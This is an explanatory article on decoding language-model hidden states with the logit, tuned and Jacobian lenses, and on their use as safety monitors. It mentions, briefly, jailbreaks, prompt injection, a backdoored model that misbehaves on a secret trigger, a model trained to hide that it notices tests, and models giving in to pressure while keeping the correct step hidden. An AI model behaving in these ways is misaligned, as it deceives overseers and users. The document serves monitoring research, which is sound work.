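# Decoding a language model's intermediate layers to detect unsafe intent

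## How the logit lens turns a hidden state into words

A language model computes its reply in a long series of steps, called layers, and normally only the result of the last layer becomes text. The logit lens is a method for turning the numbers from an earlier layer into words too. It dates from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT, another language model, that had used essentially the same method a few months before. People who work on AI safety have since adopted the logit lens in the hope of spotting trouble early, such as a harmful request or a goal that never appears in the model's answer. How well this works depends a great deal on which layer they read.

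### From text to a running sum

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and GPT-2's has 50,257 entries. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. Because a lens returns tokens, it has no single entry for a concept that takes four of them.

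The model then swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2 the list has 1,600 entries. This vector passes through the layers, 48 of them in that model, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text (earlier ones only, never later ones). The other part, a small neural network known as an MLP, works on one position at a time. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as follows, leaving out some normalisation:

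h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output of layer l + MLP output of layer l

Here h_l is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token position after layer l. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that point. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A layer can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

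After the last layer, three operations turn the hidden state into a prediction. First, normalisation shifts the vector and rescales it to a standard size. The model then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of 1,600 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, which is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as the token's row. Finally, softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are all positive and sum to one. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

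### Leaving out the later layers

Nothing in those last three operations requires a vector from the last layer. Any hidden state has the right number of entries. The logit lens therefore applies the same operations early, in the form that Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary for one position at one layer, and this ranking is called a readout. At the last layer, the readout is the model's own prediction.

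Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the final vector as h_l plus the sum of all later updates, and point out that the logit lens sets those updates to zero. So the top token of a readout at layer l is the token the model would rank highest if every later layer added nothing.

In a made-up example, hidden states have two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and there is no normalisation. The rows of W_U are (2, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (−1, 1) for "Paris". At the end of "The Colosseum is in the city of", the hidden state in a middle layer is (1, 0.5). The three scores are 2, 1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into 69%, 25% and 6%, so the top token in the readout is "the". The remaining layers add a total of (−0.5, 1), making the final state (0.5, 1.5). The scores become 1, 3 and 1, and the model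 answers "Rome" with a probability of 79%. The earlier readout correctly described a model that stops at the middle layer, but it was not a forecast of the full model's output.

The example also assumes that "Rome" lies along the direction (0, 2) in the middle of the model, as it does at the end. Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that this need not hold, because only the last layers have to line up with W_U, and an earlier layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows. When the assumption fails, the formula still returns a ranked list of tokens, but the list doesn't mean much.

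### What nostalgebraist found in GPT-2

For GPT-2, the assumption held up surprisingly well. Nostalgebraist ran the largest version of the model on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token for every position at every other layer. The predictions tended to go through three phases from the early layers to the late ones. Some very early layers gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or the right register. The layers after those gave better guesses, which often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. Not every position went through every phase.

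The wrong guesses are the best evidence that the method picks up something real. After "We train GPT-3", an intermediate readout had "000", as though the name were GPT-3000. After "GPT-3, an", it had "enormous" and "massive", which a meaningless projection would be unlikely to produce just before a description of a very large model. After the fragment "aut", it had "oreceptor", making "autoreceptor", and only later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it had "million", and the full model was also wrong, predicting a comma where the abstract has "billion".

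The top token is only one of 50,257 entries in the ranking, so nostalgebraist also tracked where the model's final answer ranked at each earlier layer. In most cases it was already near the top by the middle of the model, even when another token still ranked first.

In one test that went differently, Nostalgebraist wrote a sentence about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter, then started a second that repeated the words "when people say". The model predicted "plasma" again, but the word ranked low at that position until the very last layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, yet anyone reading the middle layers at that position would have had no hint that it was coming.

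These observations come from a few passages that one person examined. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger test in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, using snippets of Wikipedia and four models, including the largest GPT-2. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in English text, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Around 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a layer with almost no context does best by guessing common tokens, since those ten make up about a quarter of all text. The lens itself could cause some of this, because anything trained to match the final prediction will fall back on common words when it has little information. Gupta and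 colleagues checked for this and concluded that the pattern does reflect what the early layers contain. Whatever the cause, a readout of "the" and "of" is of little use to someone looking for signs of danger.

The logit lens would show garbage on a model that performed the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated its vectors arbitrarily at every layer, even though the rotations would lose no information. Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 isn't like that. The first is the running sum, usually called residual connections. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so directions keep their meaning from layer to layer unless training changes them. The second is weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights by their squares. Squaring makes the total penalty smaller for many small changes than for one big one. A change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1 if a single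 layer makes it, but if ten layers each contribute 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 per layer, or 0.1 in total. Training therefore favours a gradual approach to the answer, with intermediate states that already resemble it.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, as nostalgebraist admits. If everything changed gradually, the readouts from the first few layers should still resemble the input, but after a single layer the readout is usually already closer to the final output than to the input token. Neither reason guarantees anything about other models.

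Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" to signal that the method is one way of getting information out of the hidden states and shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". Lincroft and colleagues explain that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of any layer's token ranking.

### What a safety monitor could do with it

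A safety monitor watches a model in use and raises an alarm or intervenes when something looks wrong. Most of what it can watch is the model's output. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on the subject warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, which is one reason to look for evidence inside the model as well.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests with replies such as "I can't help with that request." A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a jailbreak that works in general rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next. The testers still found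 a way to bypass every system they tested. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone places text in the model's input, for example on a web page the model will read, to make the model follow instructions other than its user's.

A hidden-state reading has an advantage over all of these because it comes before the answer. The model has to pass the whole prompt through its layers before it can produce its first word, and by then there is a hidden state at every position and every layer. If "sorry" or "cannot" ranks high at the end of the prompt, the model will probably refuse. If a word for a weapon ranks high, someone may want to review the prompt. Each readout also takes little compute. For the largest GPT-2, it takes about 80 million multiplications (50,257 times 1,600), a small fraction of what the model already does for each token.

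The lens also needs no examples of bad behaviour, unlike its main alternative, the linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label such as "harmful". They collect and label prompts, record the hidden states at one layer, and fit a weight to each entry of the vector so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses*, a university course chapter, that someone has to supply the labels and that every layer needs its own probe. A probe also predicts only the label it was trained on, while a lens uses the output step that the model already has.

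Still, probes can be very good at answering that one question. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Barez and colleagues describe a probe-like detector for a model deliberately trained to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector was built from little more than a contrast between "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it reached an AUROC above 0.99. But AUROC doesn't determine what score should trigger an alarm, and when harmful requests are rare, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Also, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state, not that the model uses it, and the same is true of a word in a readout.

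A probe outputs one number, whereas a lens gives a person a list of words to read, possibly including some that nobody thought to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) show that as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, its middle layers decoded to words that marked them as a prompt injection. In *DANGERLENS* (2026), a small Qwen model refused two requests, and the lens showed "credentials" in one case and "phishing" in the other. After further training on 200 harmful examples, the model answered the same prompts with unsafe text that contained those words.

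Both examples, however, come from the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the hidden state by its layer's average effect on the final layer. When *DANGERLENS* used the plain logit lens instead, the difference its method is meant to detect disappeared in one of three comparisons and shrank by more than half in the other two.

Models have different numbers of layers, so it is fairer to compare depth as a percentage. Layer 20 is 42% of the way through a 48-layer model but 63% of the way through a 32-layer one. Here, "early" or "shallow" layers are roughly the first third of a model. "Deep" layers are the rest, made up of the middle layers and the late layers, which are the last tenth. Reading a shallow layer gives the earliest result, but it saves at most part of one pass over the prompt, and there may be little to decode at that depth. Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts noisy and largely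 uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, even with the Jacobian lens.

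## GPT-Neo and BLOOM: why early layers decode to nonsense

GPT-2 was an easy case for the lens. In 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* about trying the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built to replicate GPT-3. The lens produced almost nothing useful on the GPT-Neo models. Two years later, Belrose and colleagues measured the failure and found similar trouble in two models from 2022, the multilingual BLOOM and Meta's small OPT-125M. All three are long out of date, but the lens can make the same mistake on any model.

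### How badly the lens failed

For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried a more generous version of the lens. It runs the intermediate hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it, so it skips only the layers in between:

extended logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l + F_L(h_l)))

Here F_L(h_l) is what the last layer adds when its input is h_l. Belrose and colleagues tried this version on GPT-Neo-2.7B, using part of the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture as input. Even with this added term, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, 66% of the way through.

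BLOOM and OPT-125M failed differently, in that the top token in more than half of their layers was often the input token, the word the model had just read, rather than a plausible next word. For a safety monitor, this may be worse than gibberish because it can look like a warning. If a prompt mentions a poison and the readout at that position is "poison", a keyword search of the prompt would have found the same thing.

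A lens could also be noisy and still be right on average. To check this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's real output. They compared the two averages using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log2(p(v) / q(v))

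The result is zero when the two are identical. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, so the lens typically gave the tokens in the model's output a probability 16 to 32 times too low. For comparison, in Pythia, a later EleutherAI family, the average output of the smallest model tested (160 million parameters) is only 0.0068 bits away from that of the 12-billion-parameter model.

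Belrose and colleagues argue that a bias this large rules out interpreting the successive readouts as a model updating its beliefs. A rational person's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that others can predict, because others could then profit by betting against that person. But anyone who knows which tokens the lens underrates at layer 10 of GPT-Neo can predict, without looking at the prompt, which tokens' probabilities will rise in later layers.

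### Where the error comes from

If R_l stands for everything that the layers after l add, the final hidden state is

h_L = h_l + R_l

Normalisation complicates things, so leave it out for now. A token's score is the product of its row in W_U, written w, with the hidden state:

final score = w·h_l + w·R_l

The logit lens computes only the first term, so its error for that token is exactly w·R_l. The error is small near the end of the model, where few updates remain. In early layers, R_l includes nearly all of the model's updates.

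Part of R_l is the same for every prompt. We write b_l for the average of R_l over a large amount of text. Training doesn't force b_l to be zero, so the later layers may add nearly the same vector to every hidden state. W_U will then have adapted to states that include this vector, and setting R_l to zero gives W_U a kind of input it never received during training. Because the missing vector is constant, omitting it raises and lowers the scores of the same tokens every time, which is one possible cause of the systematic bias in GPT-Neo.

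The rest of R_l depends on what is in h_l. A later layer can pick up a signal along one direction of the hidden state and add something along another. If this dependence is roughly linear, a matrix B_l can describe it:

R_l ≈ b_l + B_l h_l

and therefore

h_L ≈ (I + B_l) h_l + b_l

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. So the final layer works in different coordinates from layer l, and I + B_l converts one set into the other. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name representational drift for this misalignment between earlier states and W_U. The logit lens assumes that both B_l and b_l are zero.

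The formula is still an approximation, because layers are not linear and later attention brings in information from other positions in the text, which no function of a single hidden state can supply.

### A harmful prompt that decodes to nothing

A small constructed example shows how a lens can miss something that a probe finds at once. Hidden states have three numbers and there is no normalisation. The vocabulary has three tokens, with these rows in W_U:

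- "refuse": (1, 0, 0)
- "comply": (0, 1, 0)
- "the": (0.5, 0.5, 0)

The model has classified the prompt as harmful or harmless by an early layer, and it stores the result in the third number, 2 for harmful and −2 for harmless. A later layer multiplies that number by 1.5, adds the product to the first number and subtracts it from the second.

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early hidden state | (0.2, 0.3, 2) | (0.2, 0.3, −2) |
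| Early readout: refuse, comply, the | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 |
| Final hidden state | (3.2, −2.7, 2) | (−2.8, 3.3, −2) |
| Final output: refuse, comply, the | 0.95, 0.003, 0.05 | 0.002, 0.95, 0.05 |

The early readouts are identical because every row of W_U has a zero in third place. A linear probe that uses only the third number separates the two prompts with an AUROC of 1, and the model later refuses the harmful prompt with a probability of about 95%. So the information was present early on and the model used it, but W_U could not yet turn it into words.

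In a real model such as GPT-2, W_U has about 30 times as many rows as a hidden state has numbers, so there is probably no direction orthogonal to every row. A strong signal along an unsuitable direction will slightly shift the scores of thousands of tokens, and the top-scoring tokens may be unrelated to the signal, as happened with "Garland".

Correcting only the constant part of the error can make the lens more misleading. Suppose 99% of the prompts in the example are harmless. The average later update is then (−2.94, 2.94, 0). Adding it to the early state gives "comply" a probability of 95% for every prompt, including the harmful ones, whereas the uncorrected lens gave uncertain predictions. Distinguishing the prompts also requires converting the coordinates.

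### Vector length and outliers

Normalisation adds another error. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that hidden states in Llama 3.1 70B grow rapidly in length from layer to layer, as one would expect from a running sum. Suppose an early state has length 10 and the final state has length 100. The final normalisation divides everything by 100, including whatever remains of the early state. The logit lens normalises the early state by itself and so divides it by 10, which makes the early contents count ten times as much as they do in the real prediction.

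A few entries of the hidden state can also be far larger or more variable than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia-12B introduces two such outlier dimensions. A huge entry makes up most of the vector's length, so normalisation shrinks everything else. It also gives a large boost to tokens with a matching entry in W_U, almost regardless of the prompt. If the outliers differ in size between layer l and the final layer, the token ranking can be badly wrong.

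Outliers are only part of the problem. Belrose and colleagues compared layers by their covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the hidden state vary together. Even after they removed the two outlier dimensions, the layers of Pythia-12B grew steadily less alike the further apart they were. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, so a lens that applies the last layer's output step to earlier layers may work poorly even on the layers just before it.

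The logit lens may have worked so well on GPT-2 partly because the test was lenient. *J-lens, a failed replication on GPT-2*, a hobbyist's blog post from 2026, reports that over 60 prompts, the lens gave GPT-2 small's own next token a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer. But the output step adds a fixed bonus to each token regardless of the hidden state, and the bonus tends to be larger for common tokens. Removing it worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910. That is still far better than chance among 50,257 tokens, but much of the apparent success came from favouring common words.

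### Training a lens for each layer

The tuned lens learns the correction. It applies a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l to the hidden state and then proceeds as before:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

A_l does the job of I + B_l in the derivation above. A matrix followed by a constant shift is known as an affine map, and each layer gets its own. Belrose and colleagues train them as follows:

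1. Run the model on ordinary text, without changing its weights, and record the hidden state after layer l and the final output probabilities at every position.
2. Set A_l to the identity matrix and b_l to zero, which makes the tuned lens the same as the logit lens.
3. Apply the map to each hidden state, then decode the result with the model's own normalisation, W_U and softmax.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the model's final output and this readout. For the harmful prompt in the example, it starts at 1.34 bits.
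5. Change every entry of A_l and b_l slightly in whichever direction lowers the average divergence, and repeat.

Training the maps for every layer of a model took 250 rounds of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens, and finished in less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. It needs no labeled data because the target is the model's own output. This target also doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model itself failed to detect, which a probe trained on correct answers can learn.

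In the example, training could find a perfect solution. The best A_l adds 1.5 times the third number to the first and subtracts the same amount from the second, just as the later layer does, and b_l stays at zero. The early readout for the harmful prompt then gives "refuse" 95%. A perfect solution is possible only because the later layer in the example is linear and uses no information from other positions.

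### What the tuned lens improved

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and it made better predictions in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested, up to 20 billion parameters. They measured predictions by perplexity, where a score of 20 is as bad as guessing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity at every depth. Readouts from the 560-million-parameter BLOOM also improved greatly, whether or not the lens kept the last layer.

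An experiment with misleading examples gives the clearest sign that the earlier failures came from the logit lens, and not from a lack of useful information in the hidden states. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt had used the logit lens to show that when a prompt contains wrongly answered examples, a model's intermediate layers often give better answers than its final layer. They couldn't show this for BLOOM or GPT-Neo because the readouts were too poor. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell to the level of random guessing at the final layer.

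A flexible enough map could produce a plausible prediction from features that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, 75% of the way through the model. They found the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens, replaced the hidden state's component along each one with an average value, and ran the rest of the model. Directions with a larger effect on the lens tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a strong effect on the lens but almost none on the model. This is good evidence that the lens picks up information the model uses, though the test was done well past the early layers.

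A map trained for one layer also usually works almost as well on nearby layers, though it does worse where the covariance of the hidden states has changed more (rank correlation −0.78). A lens trained on Meta's LLaMA-13B did about as well on conversations with Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna directly. A company that monitors its model this way might therefore not need to train a new lens after every update.

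### What it did not fix

Early layers are still the hardest to decode. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with lenses trained for the 12-layer GPT-2 small, the divergence from the final output was about 24 times as high in the first four layers as in the last. Those lenses used restricted matrices to save memory, but an unrestricted tuned lens also did worst at the first layer. An affine map can convert coordinates, but it cannot replace the computation that later layers have yet to perform, so early readouts still show the common words that Gupta and colleagues saw.

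The matrices are also hard to train for large models. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so a full tuned lens needs 5.4 billion learned numbers. Pettyjohn and colleagues could not train one on their hardware, so they limited each map to the identity plus a correction built from two much thinner matrices. They trained 482 of these smaller lenses, six for every layer plus one each for the starting vector and the final normalisation, with 509 million learned numbers in total. Training them still took about 360 hours of work for a machine with four GPUs.

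A lens that better predicts the model's output is not always more useful. In *LLM Microscope* (2025), classifiers used statistics from the readouts of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to predict whether an answer would be correct. Neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens was consistently better for this, and both gave some signal from very early layers, where the decoded words mean little. *LatentLens* (2026) tested models that convert images into vectors and process them alongside text. On these image vectors, the tuned lens beat the logit lens in only one of four models, by 1.8 percentage points. In another model, it helped in early layers but lowered the share of interpretable readouts by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

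Some of the tuned lens's weaknesses come from its training objective. Barez and colleagues point out that the lens mainly shows what a model is likely to predict, and that matching the final output can hide the intermediate steps. Training also minimises the average divergence over ordinary text, which contains few requests for help with a crime, so a map can handle those requests badly and still have a low average. Belrose and colleagues did detect prompt injections from sequences of the lens's readouts, but they used a separate anomaly detector to do so.

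### Usable depth differs between model families

Newer models vary widely in the layer at which the plain logit lens starts to work. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters with short family stories. For example, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the story stops at "Elizabeth is Michael's". The right answer is always one of 14 single tokens, such as "daughter". At each layer, Curth and colleagues added up the probabilities that the lens gave to all 14.

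In every model tested, this total became very high about two-thirds of the way through. This happened earliest in Microsoft's Phi-4 and latest in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, while in the Pythia models the total rose and fell along the way. Models from the same family behaved similarly. Since the families have similar designs, Curth and colleagues suspect that differences in training determine how closely the hidden states stay aligned with W_U.

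Their own fine-tuning experiments support this. Training all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories made the answers readable at much earlier layers, especially in the larger models. Training only small matrices added to the attention parts hardly changed the depth at which answers became readable. The full training is an extreme case, because the models lost their general language ability. Still, it shows that further training can shift the readable layers without a change in the model's design, so anyone who relies on a particular layer should check it again after fine-tuning.

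Some developers use weight tying, which means using one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into scores. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that tying made the lens less accurate at the input layer, even though a tied model starts and ends in the same coordinates. They trained tuned lenses on tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model. At the input layer, the divergence from the final output was about 9.2 bits in the tied version and 7.0 bits in the untied one. They traced this difference to early training, when the output side changes the shared matrix much more than the input side does, so the first layers receive vectors that suit the output.

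EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B on the same collection of text, but only GPT-Neo ties its input and output embedding matrices. Tying may contribute to GPT-Neo's unreadable layers, but it can't be sufficient, because GPT-2 ties its matrices too. Tying might also explain why BLOOM and OPT-125M echo their input, because a hidden state that has barely changed from the input embedding will match its own token's row. GPT-2 mostly stops echoing its input after one layer, and nobody has shown why BLOOM and OPT-125M don't.

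In the latest open models, the readable layers are mostly deep. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unspoken middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Scripted participants then insisted on a wrong answer. Ni and Zou tested whether a model that gave in still had the middle step, Spain, in its hidden state. They chose the layers for each model in advance, mainly by where the Jacobian lens could read that step on a separate set of questions. These layers ran from just past halfway to about three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, started at about three-quarters in Qwen3.5-4B, lay between 80% and 90% in Qwen3.6-27B, and ran from a little past three-quarters to just before the output in Gemma-4-E4B. The comparison is rough because the selection rules differed between models.

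The plain logit lens did poorly even at these depths. When the two Qwen models and Gemma gave in, it put the middle step among the top 100 tokens at most 6 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. The Jacobian lens did so 85, 22 and 24 points more often. The step still tended to rank above the control further down the logit lens's list, but a person reading only the top would have missed it. A safety monitor would want to find an unspoken thought like this, which contradicts the model's answer.

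A method that relies on early readouts can therefore work in one model and fail in another. DoLa, which aims to make models more truthful, compares the final probabilities with a logit-lens readout from an earlier layer and favours the tokens that have gained the most. It assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models. On a test of picking the true answer from a list, it raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, but most of the other models gained nothing, and Qwen2-72B fell from 44% to 39%. In the layer-by-layer readouts, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers both stayed near zero until they rose sharply at the same layer, so earlier readouts gave DoLa almost nothing to compare with. That layer was different in each model.

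## Claude Sonnet 4.5: three lenses compared at every depth

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, which corrects each layer's coordinates without training a map to match the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it with the logit lens and the tuned lens across the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three produced meaningful words in the first third of the model. It remains unclear whether those layers contain anything that a lens could read.

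### How the Jacobian lens works

A small change to one number in a hidden state passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the final state's i-th number per unit of change in the earlier state's j-th number. The effects also reach later positions in the text, because attention carries information forward. Gurnee and colleagues average all of this into one matrix per layer:

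J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over all prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards

They compute it in four steps:

1. Run a prompt of 128 tokens through the model and store the hidden states.
2. Pick one number in the final hidden state and use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to find how it responds to every number in the earlier hidden states.
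3. Do the same for all the other numbers in the final state, and average over positions.
4. Repeat for 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text, and average again.

For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. To read a hidden state, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then decodes it as usual:

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

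If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. The earlier derivation approximated the final state as (I + B_l) h_l + b_l. Its derivative is I + B_l, so the Jacobian lens estimates the change of coordinates but leaves out the constant b_l. In the constructed example of a harmful prompt that decoded to nothing, the Jacobian lens would assign 95% probability to "refuse", as a perfect tuned lens would.

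The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens give different results when something in the hidden state tends to accompany the answer without causing it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a score for "Mars" and a score for "red", and is (1, 0) in a middle layer. In 80% of the training text where this state occurs, attention later copies "red" from another position and adds 3 to the second number, whatever the state contains. In the other 20%, it adds nothing. A small change to the middle state therefore changes the final state by the same amount, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the Jacobian lens gives "Mars" 73%. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, which gives "red" 88% when attention copies it and 27% otherwise. Its best readout is the average, 76% for "red", which is a good forecast of the output even though "red" is not yet in the hidden state.

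*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains the difference in a similar way. A fitted map captures whatever the model is likely to compute later from a concept, while the Jacobian describes the effect of making the concept very slightly stronger, a change too small to trigger much further computation.

The review explains that the average includes later positions because a model can retrieve a fact that may become useful several words later. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", for example, it immediately retrieves "basketball", even though that is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that uses only the current position would tend to miss this, and variants of the Jacobian lens with that restriction did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests.

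### What the lenses show at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues took readings at 25 evenly spaced layers and gave depth as a percentage. Neighbouring readings are about 4 percentage points apart, so the ranges below have gaps between them.

| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | No meaningful words | No meaningful words | No meaningful words |
| 38–58% | Intermediate concepts | Mostly fragments | The likely output |
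| 62–92% | Intermediate concepts | More and more of the same concepts | The likely output |
| Last few layers | The next token | The next token | The next token |

One prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color" from early in the second range, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before 58% depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onwards, with "Mars" lower on its list in some layers. On a prompt containing the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens gave mostly noise throughout.

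The boundaries come partly from measuring how closely the lenses agree. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the hidden state, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's directions were nearly at right angles to those of the other two, and any two lenses rarely gave the same top token. Between 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the cosine between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens rose from near 0 to about 0.7, but their readouts still differed greatly. After that the readouts converged as well, and in the last few layers all three lenses were almost identical.

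Disagreement alone can't show that every early readout is meaningless, since one lens might be right and the others wrong. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured the excess kurtosis of the Jacobian lens's scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above or below the rest:

excess kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)^4 − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve. In a vocabulary of 50,000, ten tokens that each score 10 standard deviations above the mean would add about 2 to it. In Sonnet 4.5, it was near zero for the first third of the layers, so the scores there looked much like random noise. It then started to rise, and fell again in the last few layers. High kurtosis doesn't show that a readout is correct, because a lens that always gave the same irrelevant word a huge score would also have high kurtosis.

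Two other measures changed at about the same depth. From there on, the top word often stayed the same across neighbouring positions, as one would expect of a topic or a plan. The lens's directions also spread across most of the available dimensions, whereas in early layers they occupied only a few.

All of these measures depend on the Jacobian lens, so a flaw in the lens could produce the same boundary. Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not rely on the lens. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% depth onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So something in the model changes at that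 depth, whether or not the lens is reliable in earlier layers.

Other researchers use these percentages to choose layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a study of a model trained to notice tests without mentioning them, read layers 24 to 58 of 63 because they correspond to 38–92% of the model's depth. Fixing the layers in advance prevents researchers from picking the ones that happen to give good results. But the percentages may not carry over to other models. The reviewer repeated the layer comparison on Qwen3.6-27B and found four or five overlapping bands with less distinct edges. The layers that Ni and Zou found readable in that model lay between 80% and 90%.

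The Jacobian lens also seems to start working at an earlier layer than the logit lens in a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, tried both lenses on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4b with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, or 62% of the way through, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, or 76%.

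### Concepts the model computes but never says

To go beyond examples, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The sets cover questions with two factual steps, prompts in other languages, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words, and passages that suggest a theme without naming it. They checked whether the concept appeared among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results across values of k into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first.

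The Jacobian lens performed best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on factual questions and unnamed themes, and by a large margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing for themes and rhymes. In those two sets the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token will show punctuation.

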